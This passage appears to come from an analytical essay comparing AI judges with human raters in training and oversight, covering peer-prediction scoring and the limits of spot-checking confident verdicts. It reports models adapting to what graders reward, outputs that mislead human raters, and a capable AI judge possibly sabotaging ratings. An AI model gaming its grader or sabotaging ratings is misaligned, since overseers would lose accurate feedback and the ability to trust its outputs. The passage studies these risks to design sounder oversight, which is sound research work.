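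There is evidence that models adapt to automatic graders. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, whether a late version of o3 kept its promises depended heavily on what it believed its grader rewarded. Human raters in the study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues also accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. The studies described here don't show whether AI judges are easier to exploit than people, because none has optimised the same policy against both and compared the damage.

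Jain and colleagues give three reasons to keep people involved in rating. People and AI models have different weaknesses, so it may be harder for a policy to exploit both. A sufficiently capable AI judge might sabotage the ratings. When the question is what people want, their own preferences determine the right answer. The third reason is the hardest to dismiss because it would still hold if AI improved, but it applies less to questions of fact, where the AI already did better than people.

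Zhang and colleagues' comparison of human and AI labels gives some support to the first reason, because two human experts shared something on the preference dataset that GPT-4's labels missed. GPT-4's answers were more closely related to one expert's than the second expert's were, which seems to favour replacing the experts. But after the researchers accounted for what another run of GPT-4 would have answered, the two experts' answers had more in common with each other than either had with GPT-4's. What the experts shared could have been a bias or an insight, and newer models may miss less of it.

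Some researchers want to avoid relying on a judge's verdict. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to the AI models whose answers need checking. It scores an answer by how much it helps another, possibly weaker, model predict a third model's answer. Honest, informative answers should help more than misleading ones. As with human raters, a mistake shared by all the models could still score well.

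A developer who relies mainly on AI judges needs to know when they start to fail, but sending people only the uncertain cases won't reveal this. In the DeepMind study, the AI got about 236 sentences wrong. It was confident about 125 of them, so people would never have seen those. A policy trained against such a system would earn full reward for confident mistakes like these and could learn to produce more of them.

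Having people check a random sample of the AI's confident verdicts is a useful safeguard only if they are more accurate than the AI, and ordinary raters aren't. In a sample of 100 sentences, the AI would be wrong about 8 times and the majority vote of human raters about 18 times. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 23 sentences, and the AI would be right on 17 of them. The trained fact-checkers who supplied the study's correct answers could do these checks, but such people are scarce, and as AI judges improve, fewer people will be accurate enough.
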